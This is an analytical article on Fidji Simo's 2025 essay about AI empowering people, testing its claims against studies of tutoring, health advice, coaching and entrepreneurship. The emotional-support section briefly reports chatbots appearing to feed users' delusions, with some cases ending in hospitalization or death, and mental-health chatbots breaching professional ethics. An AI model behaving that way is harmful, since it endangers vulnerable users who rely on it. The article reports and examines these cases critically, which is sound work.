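# Fidji Simo's essay "AI as the Greatest Source of Empowerment for All"

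## What does the essay argue, and why was it written?

*AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* is an essay by the technology executive Fidji Simo. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published it on its website on 21 July 2025, a few weeks before Simo became the company's CEO of Applications. She argues that people's power over their own lives depends on six goods (knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support), that the rich have long paid others to provide them, and that AI could now provide them to nearly everyone. She also warns that AI could instead leave wealth and power with a few people.

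### Simo's career and the Applications post

Simo comes from a family of fishermen in a port city in southern France. Smith (2025) recounts in *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family to...* that she took a management degree at the HEC Paris business school, spent four years at eBay and joined Facebook in 2011 to help lead advertising in the News Feed. She was promoted in 2014 to work on Facebook's mobile advertising products and became head of the Facebook app in 2019. She joined the board of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in January 2021, became its chief executive seven months later and took it public in September 2023.

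Advertising has been part of most of Simo's career. In *Leadership Update* (2025), her letter telling Instacart's staff that she was leaving, she listed an annual rate of $1 billion in advertising and other revenue among the company's successes. Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025) credits her with a large part in Facebook's advertising platform.

Simo's connection with OpenAI began on its board, where she served for more than a year before the company hired her. OpenAI was rebuilding the board after the previous directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He soon returned to the job, and OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 March 2024 that Simo would become a director and Altman would rejoin the board.

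OpenAI (2025) published Altman's message to staff about Simo's new role on 7 May 2025, some weeks earlier than planned because of a leak. Altman wrote that OpenAI had started as a research lab and had since also become a consumer product company with hundreds of millions of users and a builder of computing infrastructure, and that each could be a large company of its own. He grouped the existing business and operational teams that bring the research to the public under the name Applications. Simo would run those teams and report to Altman, who remained CEO of OpenAI. Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to Altman.

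In practice, this put Simo in charge of most of the company's day-to-day operations. Entrepreneur's *'An Incredibly Hard Decision'* relayed a Bloomberg report that the chief operating, financial and product officers would answer to her. According to The Information, Altman had told people during the search that he was not interested in running the entire company.

The division of labour between Simo and Altman partly explains what the essay covers. Simo writes about what ChatGPT costs, who can get it, what it looks like and which features come next, all of which she would have a large say over. She barely discusses how OpenAI trains its models, how capable it should allow them to become or how it keeps them under control, because those questions stayed with Altman.

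OpenAI also had a business reason to want someone with Simo's background. Axios pointed out that the company had promised investors fast revenue growth and would probably have to add advertising to its income from subscriptions and business customers. Hiring Simo, it said, looked like a step in that direction. The essay does not mention advertising. In her letter to Instacart's staff, Simo said she was moving because she cared about AI, above all its potential to cure diseases, and found the chance to lead such work hard to pass up.

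### The text

Simo was still running Instacart when the essay appeared. Fortune (2025) had reported that her successor, Chris Rogers, would take over on 15 August, while she stayed on as chair. MediaPost's *Instacart CEO Introduces Herself As OpenAI CEO Of Apps* describes the essay as both her first memo to OpenAI's staff and her first post on the company's public blog, and adds that she would lead about a third of the company.

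The essay opens with a note of about 300 words, signed "Fidji". Simo calls herself a "pragmatic technologist", meaning someone who values technology for its effect on people's lives, and predicts that AI will open more opportunities for more people than any earlier technology. She then gives the warning about concentrated power and lists the six goods, which she calls the keys to empowerment and opportunity. Six short essays follow, one for each key. In most of them, Simo names something people need, describes why most people go without it, and explains how AI could help, usually with a statistic and a story from her own life. The subjects of these stories include a tutor from Stanford whom she hired to teach her biology, her business coach, her painting, and a party-planning website that her nine-year-old daughter built in a weekend.

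### The argument in five premises

Simo never sets out her reasoning formally, and the parts of it lie scattered between the opening note and the six essays. Put together, they come to this:

1. People's power over their own lives depends on the six keys.
2. Wealthy people have been able to buy these keys as services.
3. AI can supply such services cheaply.
4. If AI is accessible, affordable and easy to understand, most people will therefore gain power.
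5. Whether this happens depends on choices that people make now.

Simo explains power as the ability to make better decisions, shape the world around us and control our own destiny. One person can gain this kind of power without anyone else having less. If a tenant comes to understand her lease, for example, her neighbour is no worse off. It therefore makes sense to speak of giving everyone more power at once. But the definition leaves out power over other people, such as an employer's power over staff or a company's over its customers, which cannot grow for everyone at once. Simo's warning about wealth and power gathering in a few hands seems to be about this second kind, though she uses the same word for both.

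The link between the keys and power is partly a matter of definition and partly a factual claim. Almost everyone would agree that knowledge, health and free time help people direct their lives, but these six keys are less obviously the ones that matter most. The list omits political rights, legal protection, safety from violence and secure housing, all of which plainly affect how far people control their own destiny. It includes money under economic freedom, which Simo treats mainly as the ability to start a business and manage one's finances well. She may have chosen the goods an AI product might help with, which would be reasonable for someone about to sell one. In that case, the list shows where AI could be useful, but not that these goods are enough to make people powerful.

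Simo's claim that the rich have bought such services is one of fact, and it is the easiest of the five to accept. Her examples are personal assistants, household staff, private tutors, chefs and coaches, and she counts herself among the customers. The claim fits some keys better than others. People can more or less buy time and support by the hour. For creative expression and economic freedom, the obstacles she describes are a lack of training, of technical skill and of the money to start a business, and hiring somebody is only one way around them.

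The claim that AI can supply these services is mostly a forecast, although Simo often writes as if part of it had already come true. She says of AI tutoring that "it's already working", and in the same paragraph looks ahead to everyone having a personal tutor on every topic. Studies of existing products can test the first statement, but the second depends on products that did not exist in July 2025 and on people using them as she hopes.

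In places, Simo is careful not to promise that AI will fully replace people. She writes that it will not replace doctors, and that AI support is meant to fill a gap where people have nobody to talk to. Her argument therefore has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, AI only has to be better than what people have now, which is a low bar because many have nothing. In the stronger one, AI makes rich and poor more equal. Simo writes that it will "close the gap" in learning and "level the playing field" for patients. For that, AI would have to come close to what the rich already buy, and the rich would have to gain less from it than everyone else, even though they can use AI too and keep their tutors.

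The fourth premise is a conditional. Simo asks that intelligence, by which she means the abilities of AI systems, be "accessible everywhere, affordable to everyone, and easy to understand". These are separate requirements, since a free service can be unavailable in some countries, and one that is cheap and available can still confuse the people who would gain most from it. She does not say what price would count as affordable, who would cover the cost of users who pay nothing, or how anyone would tell that the conditions had been met. Meeting them also might not be enough. She begins her own essay on support by saying that for many people the biggest barriers are self-doubt, isolation and burnout, not a lack of access or opportunity. She answers that AI can help with those too, so the case for access depends here on how well AI works as a coach.

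The last premise combines a factual claim, that the outcome is still open, with an appeal to act on it. The essay is unclear about who should act. "We" sometimes means society in general and sometimes OpenAI, as when Simo writes of the new products "we" will build. Most of the choices she describes in any detail are ones a company would make. Her model is Instacart, where she says the right product design, logistics and pricing turned paying someone to shop for groceries from a luxury into a routine for ordinary families. She also calls for training workers and teaching everyone to use AI, since she expects companies to hire fewer people and some jobs to disappear. The essay doesn't discuss laws, taxes or public services.

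### A memo from an incoming executive

Constellation Research's *OpenAI's CEO of Applications pens intro missive* treated the essay as an introductory memo with an optimistic vision of AI, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Exec Has a Grand Plan to Make AI for Everyone* also called it a memo. Simo was presenting herself and her employer's products to her staff and the public. She names ChatGPT as a source of explanations and emotional support, and takes one of her statistics from OpenAI's own research. She doesn't discuss how her figures were obtained or look for evidence against her view. The argument may still be right, but readers have to do the checking that a research paper would have included. Wider access to AI, the remedy she proposes, would also bring OpenAI more business.

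Simo went on to use the same reasoning to launch products. Later in 2025, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, she introduced ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily set of updates from a user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as email and calendar. She repeated two points from the July essay, that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs and that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on chores, logistics and errands. Pulse was available at first only to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, a paid tier, but the plan was to offer it to everyone over time.

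In January 2026, Simo used the essay's argument to introduce advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which she signed for OpenAI, opens with the claim that access to AI will decide whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. It then announces that ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription at $8 a month in the United States, would become available everywhere ChatGPT is, and that OpenAI would soon test advertisements for American users of Go and the free version. Advertisers would therefore pay part of the cost of access. Simo promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that OpenAI would not sell users' data to advertisers. OpenAI has since adopted the idea. Its statement on AI and human agency presents the free, advertising-supported version of ChatGPT as part of its mission and uses "self empowerment" as a heading.

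### Simo's later roles

Simo's job grew after she arrived, and by 2026 she was overseeing more than half of OpenAI's workforce, as Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*. Her title also changed to CEO of AGI Deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) connects the new title with the company's growing focus on AGI and its plan to combine its tools in a single "super-app". The Information reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026 to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital.

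In April 2026 Simo went on leave, citing her health. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over the product teams, and three other executives divided the business side between them. On 9 July she announced that, for the same reason, she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to her full-time role. Brockman kept product strategy. Her other responsibilities went mainly to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, so they now largely make the decisions about price and design that her argument relies on.

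## Can AI give people the knowledge, health advice and support that the wealthy buy?

Simo's premise is that AI can cheaply supply what the rich pay for, and this is easiest to test with knowledge. Researchers can teach some students with AI and others without it, then give everyone the same exam. Health advice and emotional support have no comparable exam, and a bad answer can do more damage.

### Do AI tutors teach twice as much as human ones?

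Simo writes that people learn "twice as much" from AI tutors as from human ones, and that the advantage over a traditional classroom is even bigger, but she names no study. The best-known similar result comes from an experiment that Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and three colleagues ran in an introductory physics course at Harvard in autumn 2023.

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial in which 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group worked at home with an AI tutor while the other attended class, and in the second week they swapped. Students sat a test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 afterwards with the AI tutor and 3.6 with the class, and in a preliminary analysis the researchers found that learning gains were about double with the AI tutor. The final score was less than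 a quarter higher with the tutor, but the gain is the rise from the first test to the second. If students started at around 2.8, they gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Li and Ahmad (2026), in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, describe the trial as randomised and add that the AI group needed less time.

However, the trial compared the AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which an instructor guides students as a group, and not with a human tutor. It therefore can't show that AI beats the one-to-one tuition that wealthy families buy. Kestin and Miller's team also wrote instructions for every lesson so that the AI would behave like an experienced teacher, which means students weren't using ordinary ChatGPT. The Hechinger Report cautioned that the findings might not apply widely, since the trial had fewer than 200 students, all at Harvard.

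Simo's claim may well come from this trial, but nothing proves it. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, a report on American students, cites the experiment and links to Harvard's news story. The company announced that report in *College students and ChatGPT adoption in the US* (2025), five months before the essay appeared. Simo's remark about traditional classrooms could also be an inference from the trial, because active-learning classes tend to teach more than lectures do. If the claim does come from the trial, it misreports a comparison with a class as a comparison with a human tutor.

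A later experiment comes much closer to testing her claim. The LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools using Eedi's online mathematics lessons. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with a human tutor checking every message before the pupil saw it.

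LearnLM and a human tutor alone were about equally good at getting pupils to correct their mistake. With LearnLM, 93.0% did so, compared with 91.2% with a human alone and 65.4% with a hint. On the harder test, the first question of the next topic, pupils answered correctly 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The likely range for the 5.5-percentage-point difference between LearnLM and the human tutor runs from 1.4 points in the human's favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's.

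This is a good result for AI, but far from twice the success rate. Measured against the hint group, LearnLM's gain was about twice that of the human tutors (10 points against 4.5), but that ratio means very little with a range that wide. The tutors also rewrote or edited about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the experiment compared human tutors working alone with human tutors working with an AI. A school using this system would still have to pay tutors, although most of the tutors said the most useful feature was being able to help several pupils at once.

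*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) allows a rougher comparison across many more students. It pools 14 randomised trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test unaided. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Structured programmes of human tutoring have averaged 0.29, or about the 61st percentile. These averages give no sign that AI teaches twice as much, but they don't establish that human tutors are better, because the students, subjects and tests differ and some of the AI trials lasted only a single session.

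### Learning with a chatbot, then working without one

Results varied widely around the average, and some students learned less with AI than without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school mathematics students one of two tutors based on GPT-4, or neither. The first worked like the standard ChatGPT. The second was instructed to protect learning, for example by giving teacher-designed hints instead of the solution. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48% with the first tutor and by 127% with the second. On the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used the first tutor got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI, apparently because they had relied on it as a "crutch". The second tutor removed most of this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had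 never had AI.

That paper was public a year before Simo's essay, and OpenAI links to it in the same student report that mentions Harvard, as evidence that the right prompt matters. OpenAI therefore already knew of one experiment in which a carefully built tutor helped and another in which an ordinary chatbot did harm, but the essay's claim that "it's already working" reflects only the first.

Results from 2026 are more encouraging, including some for ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance.

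How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered a lot. Most asked it to explain things, and they kept most of their advantage. About one user in eleven had it do the work. Graders rated those students' first essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage had gone a week later, when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the ones who delegated may have been less interested to begin with. But experiments in which researchers steer randomly chosen students also suggest that the way students use AI matters. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes identified, steering students towards using AI as a tutor raised their later scores.

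The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in applied science and mathematics courses over three semesters. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools they thought would suit their classes, and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answer with questions, and role-plays with simulated business stakeholders. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the discouraging school experiment, were also on this team.

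Li and colleagues credit the improvement to letting instructors do the designing. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no class received a generic chatbot for comparison. More important for Simo's argument, someone who knew the students had done a lot of work before they logged in. People using ChatGPT alone at home don't have that preparation. OpenAI has tried to build some of it into the product. *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes study mode, a setting introduced in 2025 to encourage deeper learning over quick answers. But students have to choose to use it, and those who most want to finish their homework quickly are probably the least likely to do so.

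Finishing work faster with AI does seem to be a sign of learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and concludes that generative AI has cut both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they gain from them. The study is not an experiment, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the decline. But Contractor and Reyes cite a similar pattern in China, where AI lowered secondary school students' exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest.

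Little is known about how AI affects learning beyond a few months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no long-term studies had yet shown these effects, and that OpenAI was building tools to measure them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), one of the longer follow-ups, found that after a month Indian medical students retained 61% of what they had learned with AI and 36% of what they had learned with textbooks. But every student studied one group of antibiotics with textbooks first and a different group with AI afterwards, so the topic or the extra practice at being tested could explain the gap.

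### Would a tutor for everyone close the gap?

Simo predicts that once everyone has a personal AI tutor, those who could never afford much teaching will catch up with those who could. A positive average effect isn't enough to support this prediction, which is stronger than her claim that AI can improve on what people have now. Two of the trials that Contractor and Reyes summarise are directly relevant because they took place in poorer countries. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classrooms either used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or continued as usual, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with Gemini. In Nigeria, secondary school students who practised English with a chatbot in after-school sessions gained 0.24 standard deviations. These gains are about as large as those in the American university trial, which supports Simo's weaker claim. In both trials,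 though, students had a school as well as the AI, and in Nigeria a teacher guided the sessions.

There is less evidence that AI helps weaker students catch up with others in the same group. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI helped students in the middle of the range and left the top and bottom largely unchanged. Many students also ignore a tutor they already have. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, Tejada-Simón (2026) reports building one for a biochemistry course at a Texas pharmacy school, but could confirm only 16 active users among 119 students in its first term. The class's average on the relevant exam still rose to 81.4%, from 74.0% the year before, but it is hard to credit the tutor when so few students are known to have used it. An instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues also noticed that some students used the AI a lot while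 the rest used it once. If the keenest students use free tutors most, wide access could raise everyone's scores a little but leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

Simo also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. It is unclear which study she means. The figure is not in OpenAI's student report, whose survey began in December 2024 and left out people with little or no interest in using AI. Even if the figure is right, it measures what users believe, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them learn. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much using it would have raised their scores a week later. They guessed 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Students who used AI learned more but rated their own knowledge no higher than the others.

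OpenAI now describes AI more modestly than Simo did. Its *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that people have up to 70 million conversations a week with ChatGPT to test what they know, but also says that AI cannot replace a teacher's judgment or the work students must do to learn.

### Health advice

Simo says she is most excited about AI in health, for personal reasons. A few years before the essay, she developed a complex chronic illness that doctors poorly understood. Her specialists were some of the best in the world, but they did not talk to one another. She had to piece their findings together herself, which is why she hired the Stanford tutor. She later founded a research institute for chronic illnesses. Most people can't do what she did, and Simo writes that with AI "they won't have to".

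AI could plausibly replace the tutor Simo paid for. Explaining a lab result or a medical term in plain language is close to what the AI tutors in the learning trials did well. But Simo also had specialists, who provided the tests and diagnoses she was trying to connect. A patient who waits months for an appointment, or cannot afford one, has far fewer findings to connect. Understanding the healthcare system better would help that patient, but they would still need access to tests such as scans.

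As evidence, Simo writes that nearly nine in ten American adults struggle to understand and use health information, and that this leads to more than $200 billion a year in avoidable costs. She does not name a source for either figure. The second needs more care because it is a claim about cause. People who find health information hard to use may also be older, poorer or sicker than average, and any of these could raise their medical bills. An estimate would have to separate those effects to show how much money clearer explanations would save. Even then, AI would save only the part of the avoidable costs caused by confusion it can clear up.

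She also wants AI to offer second opinions, which is much harder than explaining. In the British tutoring experiment, the LearnLM Team gave the model the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Tutors later found only five factual errors in its 3,617 messages. A patient at home has to describe the problem without knowing which symptoms matter, and nobody checks the reply before it arrives. A patient who is falsely reassured may also not find out until the illness gets worse, whereas a student discovers a misunderstanding at the next test. High accuracy on well-described problems is therefore weak evidence that people will make better decisions about their own symptoms, which the learning trials don't measure.

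Simo's proposal that AI give second opinions is also hard to reconcile with her assurance that it won't replace doctors, because giving second opinions is normally part of a doctor's work. She may mean that a doctor would still make the final decision, which would be a reasonable safeguard for patients who have a doctor. But the people she most wants to help often don't have one, so they may get only the chatbot's opinion.

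Finally, Simo imagines an "always-on companion" that nudges people towards small daily improvements in habits such as sleep, food and exercise. Its mistakes would usually do less harm than a wrong diagnosis, and few people can pay for a personal health coach, so AI would only have to be better than no coach. The likely difficulty is getting people to keep using it. Students often left a free tutor unused even with an exam coming up, and people trying to go to bed earlier have no such deadline to motivate them.

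### "Katia in their pocket"

Simo says her business coach, Katia, transformed her career, and she used to joke that everyone needs a "Katia in their pocket". She now thinks ChatGPT can provide this, and points out that people already turn to it before a difficult conversation, after a setback at work or while grieving. Most people have no therapist or coach, and those who do often see them for an hour a week or less. Simo says an AI coach could be available all day, draw on a full understanding of the user's life and reveal subconscious patterns.

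Someone awake with worry at three in the morning has few places to turn besides an AI, and putting a feeling into words can help even if the listener is a machine. But constant availability is an advantage only if more contact is better. Bastani and colleagues' students also had unlimited help, and it left them less able to manage alone. Emotional support may not work like algebra, but it could also make people more reliant on help instead of better at handling the next setback. To find out which happens to people who talk to an AI coach every evening, researchers would have to follow their lives outside the chat. User ratings would not be enough, because people who have come to depend on a coach may well rate it highly.

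The British tutors' corrections give a small indication of what AI still lacked in this role in 2025. The tutors most often edited LearnLM's messages to adjust the pace before a pupil became frustrated (44% of edits). Another 20% of edits changed its tone or persona. One tutor liked to greet children she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. The coach Simo describes would have a far more intimate record, because her idea depends on people telling it about every part of their lives. She does not discuss who would hold that information.

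The essay does not mention any risk from emotional support either. Simo discussed such risks publicly four months later. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*, recounts an interview in which she said that mental health had been one of her first initiatives at OpenAI and that she had immediately seen the need for it. By then, there were reports of "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which a chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions or paranoia. Some of the reported cases ended in hospitalization, divorce or death.

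According to Paoli, hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent every week, a figure he attributes to an audit released by the medical journal BMJ in October 2025. That is well under 1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. People who are already unwell may seek out ChatGPT, as Simo hoped people in difficulty would, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress. The figure does mean that a very large number of people using a product sold partly as a coach need better help than a coach can give. Paoli also mentions Brown University research that found chatbots giving mental health advice systematically broke the ethical standards of bodies such as the American Psychological Association.

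Simo told the interviewer that Meta had not been good at anticipating the risks its products would create for society. She said OpenAI had the culture to deal with such risks early, but the process she described sounds more like catching up. New behaviours emerged every week with the features the company launched, she said, and each could be "another safety challenge to address". Under her, OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts and began work on predicting users' ages. Both measures are meant to protect the young, and would do little for an isolated adult who talks to ChatGPT all day, the sort of person the essay hopes to help.

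## Can AI widen creative expression, economic freedom and free time?

For creative expression, economic freedom and time, people mostly want something made or done, such as a picture, a website or a booked holiday. What the result is worth to them matters more than whether they could have managed alone. A baker can use an advertisement that AI wrote for him, whereas the experiments on tutoring suggest that a student who has AI write her essay learns little from it.

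### From imagination to picture

Simo believes that everyone is born creative, but that many people lack the training, time or money to paint, write or compose what they imagine. Her example is her own painting. The images in her head are far more realistic and complex than anything she can paint, so she describes them to an image generator and keeps revising until the picture matches. She says that seeing the image on a screen helps her get it onto canvas.

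The example assumes someone who already knows what she wants to see. Simo can reject a picture because it differs from the one in her head. Someone with only a vague idea, such as a birthday card with a dragon on it, will probably accept the first attractive result, so the composition, the colours and the dragon's expression will come from the model. That person gets a card they could not have drawn, but less of what is in it comes from them.

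Almost a third of Gen Z users credit AI tools with giving them new ways to express themselves, according to Simo's essay, which names no source for the figure and gives no other statistic here. Such a survey would be weak evidence of learning, but people are fairly good judges of whether they feel able to express themselves. Taken at face value, the figure means that more than two-thirds did not report this benefit.

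Experiments show that AI can make up for a lack of skill, at least in writing. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier trials in which people used AI for tasks such as writing press releases, advertising copy and consulting memos. They wrote better text more quickly, and the weakest performers tended to gain most. The largest average effects were about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. These findings may not extend to creative work such as poetry, because commercial writing has to satisfy a client, while a poet may be writing only for themselves.

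Simo also predicts that AI will make the world "a much richer place", which would require people's work to be varied as well as better. If millions of people ask the same few models for similar things and accept the most likely answer, each may be pleased with the result and not notice that it closely resembles everyone else's, because they see only their own.

The evidence from business on whether AI makes people's work more alike is mixed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that after ChatGPT's release, people working alone launched products with more distinctive combinations of features. Otis and colleagues found both more and less sameness when they gave some Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and later asked what they had changed. Among owners who were already doing well, those with the adviser used 20% more uncommon words in their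 answers than those without it, a sign of more individual ideas. Among owners who were doing badly, the adviser made them more likely to mention discounts and advertising. Pictures and songs may differ from businesses, but the Kenyan result suggests that AI gives people generic results unless they have a clear idea of what they need.

People can also lose a creative tool when a company changes its plans. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI announced it would shut down Sora, its video-generation app, six months after launch, and would not offer video generation in ChatGPT. The week before, Simo had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business users.

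### Starting a business alone

Simo argues that AI can widen economic freedom by reducing the money and technical skill needed to start a business. One person can now think up a product, build a prototype, market it and launch it without writing any code. Simo's nine-year-old daughter showed her party-planning website to other children and began taking on "clients" without needing her parents' help.

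AI made the website for this business easy to build, but a real party planner has to buy supplies, turn up on the day and find customers outside her own class. The girl's parents also covered her living costs, help that most new founders lack.

Simo puts the average cost of starting a small American business at around $30,000 and calls this impossible for most aspiring entrepreneurs, but she gives no source. Such an average combines restaurants, which need premises and ovens, with consultancies that need a laptop, so it is a poor guide to what any one founder will spend. Low-code tools such as Shopify, which let people build an online shop with little or no programming, had already made online businesses less expensive to start. London Business School describes research on these tools by Bryan Stroube and Gary Dushnitsky. Someone using them can start an online venture for a few hundred dollars.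 AI can help with product descriptions and marketing, but it doesn't reduce costs such as a restaurant's rent.

She also cites a 2024 Shopify report in which people running businesses alone launched them 70% faster with AI than without it. She gives neither a title nor a link, and the report has not been found. Shopify (2024) did publish figures on AI that September, but they included merchants' plans, with half intending to use AI to produce content that year and a third to support marketing. Even if the 70% figure is genuine, AI may not be the reason, because founders who adopt it early may be quicker with any software. Launching faster also doesn't show that founders gained economic freedom, since a business that opens sooner can still close within months.

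Better evidence that AI helps people start businesses comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses registration records for more than 12.8 million new firms and finds a substantial rise in start-ups after ChatGPT's launch. Small firms and first-time founders account for all of the rise, as Simo would predict. But it was concentrated in areas with more AI expertise, which fits badly with her promise that AI will help people "no matter their age, credentials, or zip code". The records show where firms opened but not which founders used AI, so the paper has to infer AI's effect by comparing places.

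Many of the new ventures may not last. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship* reports that much of the growth in one-person launches came from short-lived products that their founders had put little into, while teams used AI to improve the quality of their products. This doesn't necessarily count against Simo, because more people can risk failure if trying an idea takes a weekend instead of their savings. But it does mean that a rise in new businesses is weak evidence that more people are making a living from them.

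### Good advice and bad choices in Kenya

The Kenyan trial tested whether AI helps people run an existing business. Otis and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, including poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About half received free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms. The others received a business guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing changes to their business. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenues and profits over two months.

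On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The loss is the firmer result, because in the working paper the likely range for the stronger owners' gain just included zero.

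Successful and struggling owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they followed different suggestions. One successful owner found other ways to get power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories at a cyber café. Among struggling owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 51% of those with it. A price cut that brings in no extra customers lowers income. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the effects on revenue and profit.

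The result is a problem even for the weaker version of Simo's argument, in which AI only has to be better than what people have now. On average, the struggling owners would have earned more with the alternative, a guide that almost nobody used.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests why AI narrows gaps in some studies and widens them in others. AI narrowed them when it supplied expertise that weaker workers lacked, or when it did the task reliably well. An assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support agents, for example, raised novices' productivity most. The Kenyan owners got open-ended advice and had to decide what to act on. Simo's daughter had parents who could see that the confetti cannons were a mistake, but anyone who starts a business alone with ChatGPT has to judge its advice much as the Kenyan owners did.

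GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and today's models would probably give better advice. They might ask about a shop's profit margins before suggesting a discount. But the stronger owners did well with much the same advice, so a newer model would help the weaker owners most if it left less to their judgment.

Simo also suggests that people who don't want to start a business could use AI as a "trusted financial guide" to saving, budgeting, investing and debt. She says only a third of American adults can correctly answer basic questions about finance. The rest may also be the least able to tell which of the AI's suggestions suit them. Still, household budgeting has more standard right answers than running a shop, so AI may be more useful for budgeting.

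### Fewer jobs and the promise of retraining

Simo concedes that companies will hire fewer people because their existing teams will get more done, though she expects many new jobs to appear. The one-person businesses she describes also involve less hiring, since their founders no longer need to employ a programmer. *AI as "Co-founder"* found that new firms in parts of China strong in AI had fewer shareholders and smaller executive teams, and that repeat founders were running leaner firms.

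OpenAI sees no mass loss of jobs so far. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, concludes that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". The company argues that a job can survive even if AI does many of its tasks, because customers want a person, an institution needs somebody to be accountable, or lower prices increase demand. These are sensible reasons, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The conclusion is also compatible with Simo's prediction, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates but dismisses nobody leaves fewer openings for graduates without displacing any current worker.

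Freelancers are the workers most like Simo's independent founders. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, finds that demand for their services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This helps freelancers who win such projects, but is less help to a logo designer whose clients now make their own logos with ChatGPT.

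Simo's main response to the disruption was *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025), published in September 2025. She wrote that OpenAI could not eliminate the disruption but could help people learn to use AI and find employers who needed them. An OpenAI Jobs Platform would use AI to match workers with companies, with a track for local businesses and governments. Workers could demonstrate their skills through OpenAI Certifications, and the company committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Simo admitted that retraining programmes have a "mixed record" and have not always led to better jobs or higher wages. She argued that this one would do better because employers such as Walmart would help ensure that it taught the skills they needed.

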